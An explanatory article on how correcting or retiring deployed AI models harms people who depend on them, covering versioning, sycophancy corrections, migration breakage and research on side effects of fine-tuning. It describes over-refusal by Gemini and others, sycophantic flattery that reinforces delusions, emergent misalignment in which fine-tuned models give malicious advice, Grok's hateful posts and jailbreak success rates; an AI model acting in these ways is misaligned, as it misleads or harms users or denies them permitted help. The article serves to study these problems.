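# Harms from changing deployed AI behavior that users have come to depend on

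## What a deployed model is and who comes to depend on it

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that made it already use, either in a chat app or through other software that sends requests to the model. Developers keep adjusting these models after release. Some of the adjustments are *value corrections*, which are deliberate changes to what a deployed model is disposed to say, refuse or encourage that a developer makes because it judges the old disposition wrong or harmful. For example, a developer may decide that its model flatters people too readily, gives unsafe advice or goes along with sexual role-play, and change the model so that it stops.

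By the time a company corrects a deployed model's behavior, people have built habits, products and sometimes close attachments around the old behavior, and the correction can hurt them. The best-known case is GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI tried to correct its flattery in 2025, and many users fought the model's removal.

### What sits behind a model's name

The core of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a very large body of text and then through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples or ratings of the behavior they want. Providers use fine-tuning to shape a model's manner and what it refuses to do. Some also let customers fine-tune a private version.

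What a user sees depends on more than the model's weights. In a chat app, the provider places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the apps for Claude, the company's family of models, use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage habits such as discussing topics objectively. Providers also run classifiers, separate AI systems that scan requests or answers and can block them. Some services also have a router, which decides which model answers a given message and sometimes overrides the user's choice.

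Developers mostly reach models through the API (application programming interface) instead. Their program sends a request that names a model, then uses the text it gets back. Developers write their own system prompt, so the same model can behave differently in the API and in the app.

The name a developer requests affects whether the model behind it can change. A *snapshot* is a dated, fixed version that a developer can request by its exact name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. The two can look alike. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Parts of the service can change even when a developer uses a snapshot. Anthropic keeps the weights constant but may alter the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the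 step that picks each next piece of text), and it warns that this occasionally produces minor differences in behavior.

Users of a hosted model can use only the versions its provider chooses to serve. Some developers publish their models' weights, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can then keep running a known version.

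### How a provider can change the behavior

The simplest way to change a deployed model is to retrain it and keep its name. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made it more natural in conversation, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. ChatGPT users could read the note and notice the new style, but they could not keep the old version. Such notes can lack detail. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it admitted that it could not explain exactly how the responses differed, because measuring and describing changes in behavior was still a research problem. When a provider publishes nothing, users see only *behavioral drift*, in which the same inputs to a model with the same name begin to get different responses.

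In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies on what they disclose about changes after release. Eight kept a public changelog, but at most four used it to document changes in the behavior of existing versions. Coverage of launches and prices was far better.

Moving an alias has much the same effect on software. OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest on May 5, 2026, and its *Changelog* records new snapshots behind the alias on May 28, June 24 and August 6. Developers can avoid these changes by requesting a snapshot instead, and OpenAI recommends a different model for production use. In a 2023 post, which a user quotes in the developer-forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI said it offers fixed versions because a new model may improve on most measures and still get worse at some tasks. But customers need to know that an alias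 moves before they can decide to use a snapshot. Only two of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently stood for. DeepSeek put ten documented releases behind the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months.

Editing the system prompt is quicker because it needs no training. In January 2026 OpenAI edited the prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. Users could still pick another style in their settings, but most changes leave them less choice. Developers on the API write their own prompts, so they do not receive edits to the app's prompt. Outsiders can see only some of these edits. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but it does not publish the versions for other chats.

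Developers can also change numerical settings. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings. By mistake, it also shortened it at a third, "Extended", which some users select to get longer reasoning. It restored that setting on February 4.

A provider can also add a filter or a router without changing the model. In autumn 2025 OpenAI was sending sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models it considered better at handling them, whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Anthropic was more open about the switch when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If its classifiers flag a request as touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The app tells the user about the switch,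 but the user cannot decline it. Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some flagged requests would be harmless. API developers get a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves, as Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* explains.

Last, the provider can withdraw the model. *Deprecation* is the announcement that a model will be shut down on a stated date, and the model still works until then. *Retirement*, or shutdown, is the end of access, though the company may keep the weights. Users notice a retirement and cannot refuse it, although a provider may grant *legacy access*, which is continued use of the older model after it has stopped being the default. The length of warning varies with the provider and the product. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed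 GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no deprecation period but kept it in the API for developers. OpenAI restored it to ChatGPT for paying users within days. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it.

In the app, a model's retirement can look like a sudden change of character. After OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, conversations that people had started with them continued on the successor models.

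### Who adapts to a model

People who use a model at work learn how it tends to behave, much as they would with a colleague. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, describes users who had spent substantial time learning the model's quirks, refining their prompts and arranging whole processes around its particular outputs. They described its removal as a collapse that wiped out this work. These accounts come from people upset enough to protest, so they show what such dependence is like but not how common it is.

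This is *instrumental dependence*, reliance on a model as a working part of a job, product or routine. Some people who turn to a model for company or emotional support form a *relational attachment*, an emotional bond with the model as a companion or confidant. For them, a new model that does the same tasks may not make up for the loss of the old one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites a study by Banks (2024) of the closure of the companion app Soulmate AI, whose users described the loss as anything from a technical disappearance to a death. One person can have both forms of dependence. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and role-play, and who complained that GPT-5 had damaged their ability to work.

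Developers who build software on a model depend on it more literally, because their code may expect answers in a fixed format and cannot adapt to a surprise as a person can. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), when a provider changes a model behind an unchanged connection, the results can include lower accuracy, refusals of requests the model used to accept, and output that other programs can no longer read. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined some 3,900 code changes in open-source projects that matched the retirement of a model. In 94% of them, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into the program. The share was higher in a subset checked by hand. People who use such software depend on the model indirectly, and many will not know which model it is.

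Researchers need the model to stay the same for a different reason, which is that results count for more when others can repeat them. Even a change that every other user welcomes can make an experiment harder to repeat. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that 47.8% of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Only 14% of the mentions of these models gave an exact snapshot, so in most cases a later reader cannot tell which version produced the result. Medical research relies on closed models too. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review that counted over 4,600 clinical studies evaluating language models, in which OpenAI's models made up about 66% of those tested.

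### Hyrum's law, and why it covers flaws

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. Hyrum Wright, who worked on Google's core code libraries, found that even the simplest change to a library could cause failures in some distant system. He concluded that with enough users, somebody will come to rely on every observable behavior of a system, regardless of what is documented. This is now called Hyrum's law. For instance, programmers get used to a library's speed, even if it was never guaranteed, and write code that fails when the library slows down. They can also come to rely on mistakes. If a function returns a slightly wrong value for long enough, someone will write code that corrects for it, and that code will break when the function is fixed.

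Chat models are an extreme case of Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb that says if a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whether or not the provider promised it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and they could observe its tone, the length of its responses, its readiness to agree and its willingness to role-play. Almost none of these behaviors are promised. The law does not cover how many people will depend on a given behavior, how badly a change would hurt them, or whether the provider owes them anything.

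Suppose a furniture shop runs a customer-service tool on a model that writes overly long answers. When a customer asks about returning a lamp, the model explains that the shop accepts returns within 30 days with a receipt, then adds two paragraphs of reassurance. The shop's developer adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to be brief and write at most two sentences. The model always overshoots, but its four-sentence answer happens to include everything the customer needs. Then the provider trains a new version to be less wordy. The new model follows the instruction exactly and replies only that yes, the shop accepts returns. The shop changed nothing, but its prompt had only worked because the old model exceeded the limit, and customers start turning up on day 40 without a receipt.

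The shop is invented, but providers' documentation describes the same mechanism. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers that the model is more concise by default than GPT-5.5, and that an old instruction such as "Be concise" can now make answers too brief. A few months later, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* described GPT-6 Astra as inclined to detailed, heavily formatted responses, so a developer who had deleted the instruction might want it back. Anthropic likewise warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can make its output worse. Providers also have to adjust their own prompts. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's prompt and argues that it must keep up with the model's changing quirks.

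Wordiness is a mild fault, and few people would want a provider to preserve it just for the shop. The choice is harder with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Every further week of easy agreement may harm a user in that state. But another user may rely on the same warmth to get through a bad month or finish a book.

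OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop directly answering questions like whether to leave a boyfriend, and would instead help people think them through. In comments reported by Willison, Casey Fiesler, a professor, said that the model should be more careful with such questions, but that someone who already relies on it for advice about their life could lose that support without warning.

Users are harmed whether a developer corrects a flaw or leaves it in place, but the harm from a correction is easier to see. People who lose something in a correction tend to know it the same day and can complain, while a person whom the model has flattered into a bad decision may never connect the two. The same person can also be harmed by the old behavior and distressed when it goes. Delaying the correction does not solve the developer's problem, because more people adapt to the flaw while it remains,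 and a later correction will affect them too.

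## Why correcting one behavior changes others

A developer who trains flattery out of a model often changes other behaviors too, such as how readily the model accepts new evidence or how often it refuses a request. So a correction can hurt people who never depended on the flaw but did depend on another behavior that changed with it.

### How a change spreads through a model

The same weights produce a model's medical answers, jokes and refusals. Fine-tuning uses example conversations to adjust these weights in small steps, making the replies in the examples more probable. Few if any weights affect only one behavior, such as flattery, so each adjustment also changes the model's replies to other messages, including ones nobody thought to test.

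The examples can also fit more than one rule. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 conversations in which the model points out flaws in a user's weak business plan. The developer wants the model to tell people the truth about their plans, but the examples also fit a rule of finding fault with everything, disagreeing with the user, or being curt. Learning any of these rules would make the example replies more probable, so training could instill any of them. The difference shows only in later conversations, such as when someone shares a good plan or writes to the model after a funeral.

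Which rule the model learns depends partly on its earlier training. It was first trained on human writing, in which some traits tend to occur together. For instance, people who write gently often avoid contradicting the person they are writing to. Training the model toward one trait can therefore strengthen the others.

### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence that changing one behavior changes others comes from experiments that made models worse on purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the most informative control from Betley and colleagues' work, in which they presented the same vulnerable code as material for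 a security course and the broad effect largely disappeared. Since the code was the same, the model must have learned something about the kind of assistant that would provide it without a warning.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then gave the resulting models 44 unrelated prompts. One model, trained on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared even when only a quarter of the answers were wrong.

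The team then compared the models' activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers, before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into patterns called features. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The team proposes that a model learns many kinds of character from its early training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

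Later work mostly supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features in four open-weight models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a small set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate from 27.7% to zero.

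Models fine-tuned on harmful data don't always take on a coherent persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data and found that some of the resulting models gave harmful answers while still describing themselves as aligned AI systems. The damage also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activations a question produced before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly the model would answer it afterward.

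A correction normally uses good examples, and their effects can also extend beyond the behavior they target. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment, and correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it had nothing to do with code. But brief fine-tuning had just introduced that misalignment. A disposition that formed over a model's whole training may be much harder to change.

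### Warmth, errors and agreement

Many developers train models to be friendly, and OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to sound warmer changes more than its style. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers.

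The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Their error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

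Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors.

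Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used about ten times as many conversations from the same public collection and trained one version on the original replies, with the tone unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, this neutral version's score fell from 39% to 25% on math problems and from 74% to 65% on a truthfulness test. The warm version's truthfulness score fell just as much, but its math score rose slightly. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between chatty training data and factual test questions. The larger training set may explain why their neutral control lost accuracy when the earlier study's cold control had not, but neither study establishes this. In both studies, training meant to change only tone also changed accuracy.

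If training a model to be warmer also makes it agree with users more, a developer who corrects flattery by training against agreement might make the model colder, and users who valued the warmth would lose it. This is plausible, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test it. In their warmth study, they added or removed warmth and measured the effect on errors.

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues built a set of 4,803 training examples in which the tone depended on the task: firm when the user invited false agreement, warm for emotional support, and direct or professional elsewhere. All three models they trained on it became less sycophantic. Ratings of their counseling answers rose slightly for two models and fell for the third. So a correction need not make a model cold, at least if the training also includes warm replies to people who need them. But the correction was weak. On Llama-3.1-8B,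 the share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose only from 3.7% to 9.6%.

### What a less agreeable model can lose

There is firmer evidence of a different harm: a model trained not to give in to objections may also stop responding to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked models a question and then challenged their answers. When a model was right, they objected without giving a reason, and the model should have kept its answer. When it was wrong, they supplied a note with the relevant evidence, and the model should have changed its answer.

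They then fine-tuned four small open-weight models to resist the baseless objections. On fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 53.7 points less often when it saw the evidence. On questions about obscure people and works, however, the same kind of training improved both abilities. Training for both at once helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two abilities still did not improve together.

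The same pattern appears in much stronger models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models a suggestion that contradicted their answer and varied who made it. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic by this measure, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected good corrections.

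Shapira and colleagues also intervened inside two small open-weight models, because comparing two models cannot show that one behavior causes the other. Out of billions of weights, they found the 1,000 that contributed most to agreement with users and set them to zero. The models then agreed with users less and kept almost all of their general skills. They also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources, although the researchers had not used such sources to select the weights. A model apparently uses some of the same weights to defer to a user and to learn from a document.

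This could affect people who have no interest in flattery. For example, a nurse might paste a new guideline into a chat and expect the model to revise its answer. After a correction that targeted sycophancy, the model may stick to the old guideline.

The word "sycophancy" may also cover several separate behaviors. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the mechanism behind false agreement also produces excessive praise of a user's work or validation of a user's moral views. A developer could fix false agreement without fixing the other two.

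### Gemini's images and Grok's instructions

A rule that sounds reasonable can produce bad results in cases its writers did not have in mind. In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini app the ability to create images of people, and it had tried to make sure that the images would show a wide range of people. It paused the feature within about three weeks. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics had attacked the tool for misrepresenting the race of historical figures.

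In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), the Google executive responsible admitted that some images were inaccurate or even offensive. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. First, Google had pushed the tool toward variety without allowing for requests where variety was plainly wrong. A request for a nurse, for example, leaves the person's race open, but a request for a medieval English king does not. Second, the model had become much more cautious over time and refused prompts that were not offensive.

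The second failure involved instructions. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reproduces xAI's explanation that an update late on July 7 accidentally restored outdated instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, one of them led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was replying to, even extremist ones. xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model.

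If that account is right, the episode was an accident and not a correction that went too far. It still shows that behavior can change widely without retraining. The habit of matching a conversation's tone becomes harmful when the conversation is hateful.

xAI's next repairs were corrections, and they had costs of their own. Willison (2025) recorded the changes to the prompt of Grok 4, a newer model, which had been giving its surname as Hitler. xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching the web or X for them, and later added the words "even when asked". Read literally, the instruction also stops a user who has a good reason to ask what people are writing about Grok.

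### Over-refusal

Gemini's excess caution is an example of *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For instance, a person who asks how to kill a frozen program may get a warning about violence. Corrections that make a model safer risk causing over-refusal because examples of refusal, like other examples, leave the boundary between harmful and harmless requests unclear.

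Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model safe prompts that sound dangerous and counting how many it refuses. XSTest, a widely used set that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, combines such prompts with unsafe ones. Testers need both kinds because a model could get a perfect score on the safe prompts by answering everything, or on the unsafe ones by refusing everything.

A model can also be too cautious without refusing outright. When Shi and colleagues added emotional language to medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. In some cases, the model referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

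Older safety training mostly taught models which requests to answer and which to refuse. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced what it calls safe-completions with GPT-5. This training judges the safety of the reply instead of the request, so a model can answer a borderline question with general information and leave out the dangerous details. Anthropic's fallback for Claude Fable 5 also reduces unnecessary refusals, without retraining, because the older model answers when the filter flags an app user's harmless question.

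### Narrower edits

Developers would like to change one behavior and leave the rest alone, and for that it helps to know how far a change will travel. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five small models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic, then counted how often the trait appeared on other topics. The results mostly fell close to a line:

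$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers that show the trait on the training topic, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share on another topic. $\Phi^{-1}$ spreads out shares near 0% and 100% by converting each share into a position on the bell curve. $\alpha$ sets the height of the line. The slope, $\beta$, measures how quickly the trait grows on the other topic as it grows on the training topic, so a lower $\beta$ means a narrower edit.

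The usual ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as penalizing large weights, barely changed the slope $\beta$, but training only the last few layers of the model did change it. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on home-repair advice, $\beta$ was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. With sycophancy, the models flattered users on other topics about as often as on the training topic, whichever layers were trained. These experiments added sycophancy, but if removing it follows the same pattern, a developer could not use this method to correct sycophancy in a model's medical advice without also changing its legal advice.

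Another approach, *persona vectors*, works on a model's activations. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2025, and it starts from a plain-language description of a trait such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method compares the model's average activations in two groups of replies and takes the difference as the vector. A developer can use the vector to monitor whether training is pushing the model toward the trait, or subtract it while the model writes. Less obviously, the developer can add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterward, which is called preventative steering. Because the vector supplies the flattery found in flawed training examples, the weights need to change less to fit them.

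Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested what else preventative steering changes. On three models, scores on a general knowledge test moved by no more than 2.1 points within any series of runs, but steering against hallucination, the invention of facts, had a large effect on refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination remained common. The team reported results only for unsafe prompts, so the model may have begun refusing harmless requests too. Steering against sycophancy affected refusals less, and the direction varied between tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell on another. Each figure comes from a single run.

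Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) used a similar technique in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, with a single feature in place of a persona vector. In their largest model, the technique left 62% less sycophancy than ordinary fine-tuning on the same flattering examples, and refusals of plainly harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to change only flattery. At higher strengths, however, random features reduced sycophancy just as much, which suggests that part of the effect came from disturbing the model in general.

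Both techniques limit what a model learns from flawed examples, but neither removes a disposition that a deployed model already has. Subtracting the vector as the model writes can do that. When Tang and colleagues tried it on models they had not fine-tuned, sycophancy and hallucination each fell below 6%. The text stayed coherent except in one case, where Llama's coherence score dropped to 40%. They did not test its effect on refusals, although earlier studies they cite found that such steering can weaken them.

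A developer can also change what the training rewards. Companies often train models on people's ratings of replies, and raters tend to favor replies that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a correction for this. The corrected model is the one whose replies differ least from what the normal training would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the one before rating-based training. The difference is measured by how much the probabilities of replies shift overall, so even the smallest possible correction can change a habit that somebody's work depends on.

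## How prompts, software and research break when a model changes

When a model changes, the software built on it may stop with an error, or it may keep running and give different results.

### Where an application can break

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical application run by Verint, which sells customer-service software. The application handles about 5.3 million chats a month. When a support agent needs an answer for a customer, the software finds relevant source texts and puts them in a prompt with an instruction to use only those texts. The model replies in XML, a format that labels each part of a text so that other programs can read it, and sets a flag if it cannot answer. Code called a parser then uses the labels to extract the answer for the agent.

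Verint had built this on Claude 3 Haiku. As that model neared retirement, the team tested eleven possible replacements and had problems at almost every step. Two could not produce the XML consistently, so the parser would have failed. A third, Qwen3-32B, had a similar problem until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt. Even small differences in format can break software. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that an update to GPT-4 had added formatting marks around its code, and the code would not run until they were removed.

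The rate of "don't know" answers also changed between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku, falling from 11.7% to 4.3% on Verint's own test questions but rising from 5.5% to 8% on a public question set. Verint also wants answers to sound like a human expert, without stock phrases such as "according to my sources". Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the share of answers with such phrases from 2.1% to 7.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave good answers, but the team rejected it because it took a median of 1.89 seconds on Verint's questions, compared with 1.06 for the old model.

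Unlike a parser, which can't ignore a missing label, a support agent can ignore an odd phrase. But the agent is also the last person who might catch a fluent answer that is wrong.

Other applications let the model act through tools. The model writes a function's name and input values, and the software runs the function. If a value is wrong, the function may do the wrong thing without raising an error. Tursio, which sells a search tool for company databases, similarly turns the model's output into a database query. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) ran prompts written for GPT-4-32k on two newer models. The newer models sometimes invented database columns, left out the sorting that a question about a trend needed, or mistook a column called TIMES_LATE for a date. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which the parser could not read.

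Tursio's old prompts passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. A longer, more explicit set of prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. Even small losses matter because Tursio makes 33 model calls for an average question. If each call had an independent 1% chance of error, about 28% of questions would involve at least one. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a similar chain in business software, where separate prompts check a question for safety, classify it, rewrite it, answer it and format the answer. Developers have to retest each prompt when the model changes.

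### Loud and silent failures

Some failures produce an error message. After a model is shut down, for instance, every request to it fails. One developer in Kim's study of open-source projects reported that a program could no longer draft any outreach messages because each attempt returned a 404, the standard code for "not found".

Software can also hide such an error. In another project, the program caught the failure and returned a fixed answer, so a feature for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Other programs showed an apologetic chat message or an empty result. Two people who read a sample of the code changes found hidden failures in 8% of the genuine migrations. The real share could be higher, because developers do not always describe what went wrong.

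A new model can also reject requests that the old one accepted. In the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer listed request settings that started to return errors when only the model's name changed. The developer also noted that the same input could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) with the new model, so the bill could rise even though the price per token had not.

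Changes like the higher bill cause no error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a request with no stated effort level runs at medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high effort on Fable 5.2. The request succeeds on both models, but the cost, delay and results differ. A short output limit can also cause trouble, because the model's reasoning counts toward it and may use it up before the answer begins. Some requests to Claude Fable 5 run for many minutes, so Anthropic advises developers to raise their programs' time limits before switching.

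Developers often react late even to loud failures. Kim estimates that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date. That doesn't mean 82% of the applications were broken, since only 40% of the late changes in the hand-read sample were repairs to a live product, and 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a failure. The size of the job depended on what the developer had built. These are the medians:

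| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search over documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Kim found only 62 fine-tuned applications, but they took the most work because a new base model makes the old fine-tuned version useless. Counting lines of code also leaves out the time people spend checking results, though many developers may have done little checking, since only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned a test suite. Most developers replaced one model name with another, and 8% of the code changes altered a prompt.

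### How well old prompts carry over

An early study suggested that prompts often work less well on newer models. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested four prompts for labeling text as toxic or not, a common moderation task: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a detailed definition of toxicity, and a short instruction with two examples. They ran these on five OpenAI models released over 18 months, using 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from the coding site GitHub. They treated every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of cases.

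The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. Moving from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to the June version lowered accuracy on the online comments by 9.6 points with the basic short instruction, but raised it with the prompt that included examples. OpenAI served both versions under one alias, so a developer could have received this change without doing anything. The prompt with the detailed definition had been the most accurate on four successive models, but on the fifth it was 8.7 points less accurate than the prompt with examples.

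In the GitHub discussions, toxic posts made up 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the new mistakes. A moderator relying on these models would have let more abuse through, and an overall accuracy score would not show this.

Newer studies are more reassuring. At Verint, most of the models considered as replacements for Claude 3 Haiku answered more questions correctly than it had, even with the prompt written for it. Casey and colleagues then tried to adapt the prompt to one of the new models by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the rewritten versions was clearly better. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers shortened prompts to the fewest examples that still worked on one model, then tested those prompts on other models. Most still worked, though one prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models.

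Prompts tuned closely to one model seem to do worse on others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested eleven models and found that a system prompt optimized for one model lowered the accuracy of the others by 1.4% on average. Optimization had fitted the prompt to that model's mistakes, and the other models made different ones.

Strict format requirements remain a weak point even in recent models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol 300 prompts with precise instructions, 50 times each. The newer model scored 3.9 points lower when scoring required exact compliance, but only 0.04 points lower when small differences in surface format were allowed. A person would barely notice the change, but it could break a parser.

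### When the model is a grader

Many companies use a model to score the output of another model or the work of people. When the grading model changes, the scores can change even if the work has not. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and replaced only the grader. Only one of the upgrades they tried between neighboring models made the grader reliably more accurate.

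*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways a new LLM grader can differ from the old one, each requiring a different response. If the new grader scores everything higher or lower by the same amount, the developer can adjust the pass mark. If it ranks the work differently, no adjustment will restore the old order, so the developer has to score the earlier work again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the developer should not use it.

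Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of models on research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5, which is mostly the first kind of change. Still, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% were different, though some of this would happen if the same model scored the proposals twice. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top group changed. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have seen nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same model could still tell good code reviews from bad ones. A developer therefore has to check a new grader on the task it will perform, which Zhang and Yang estimate takes about 200 calls.

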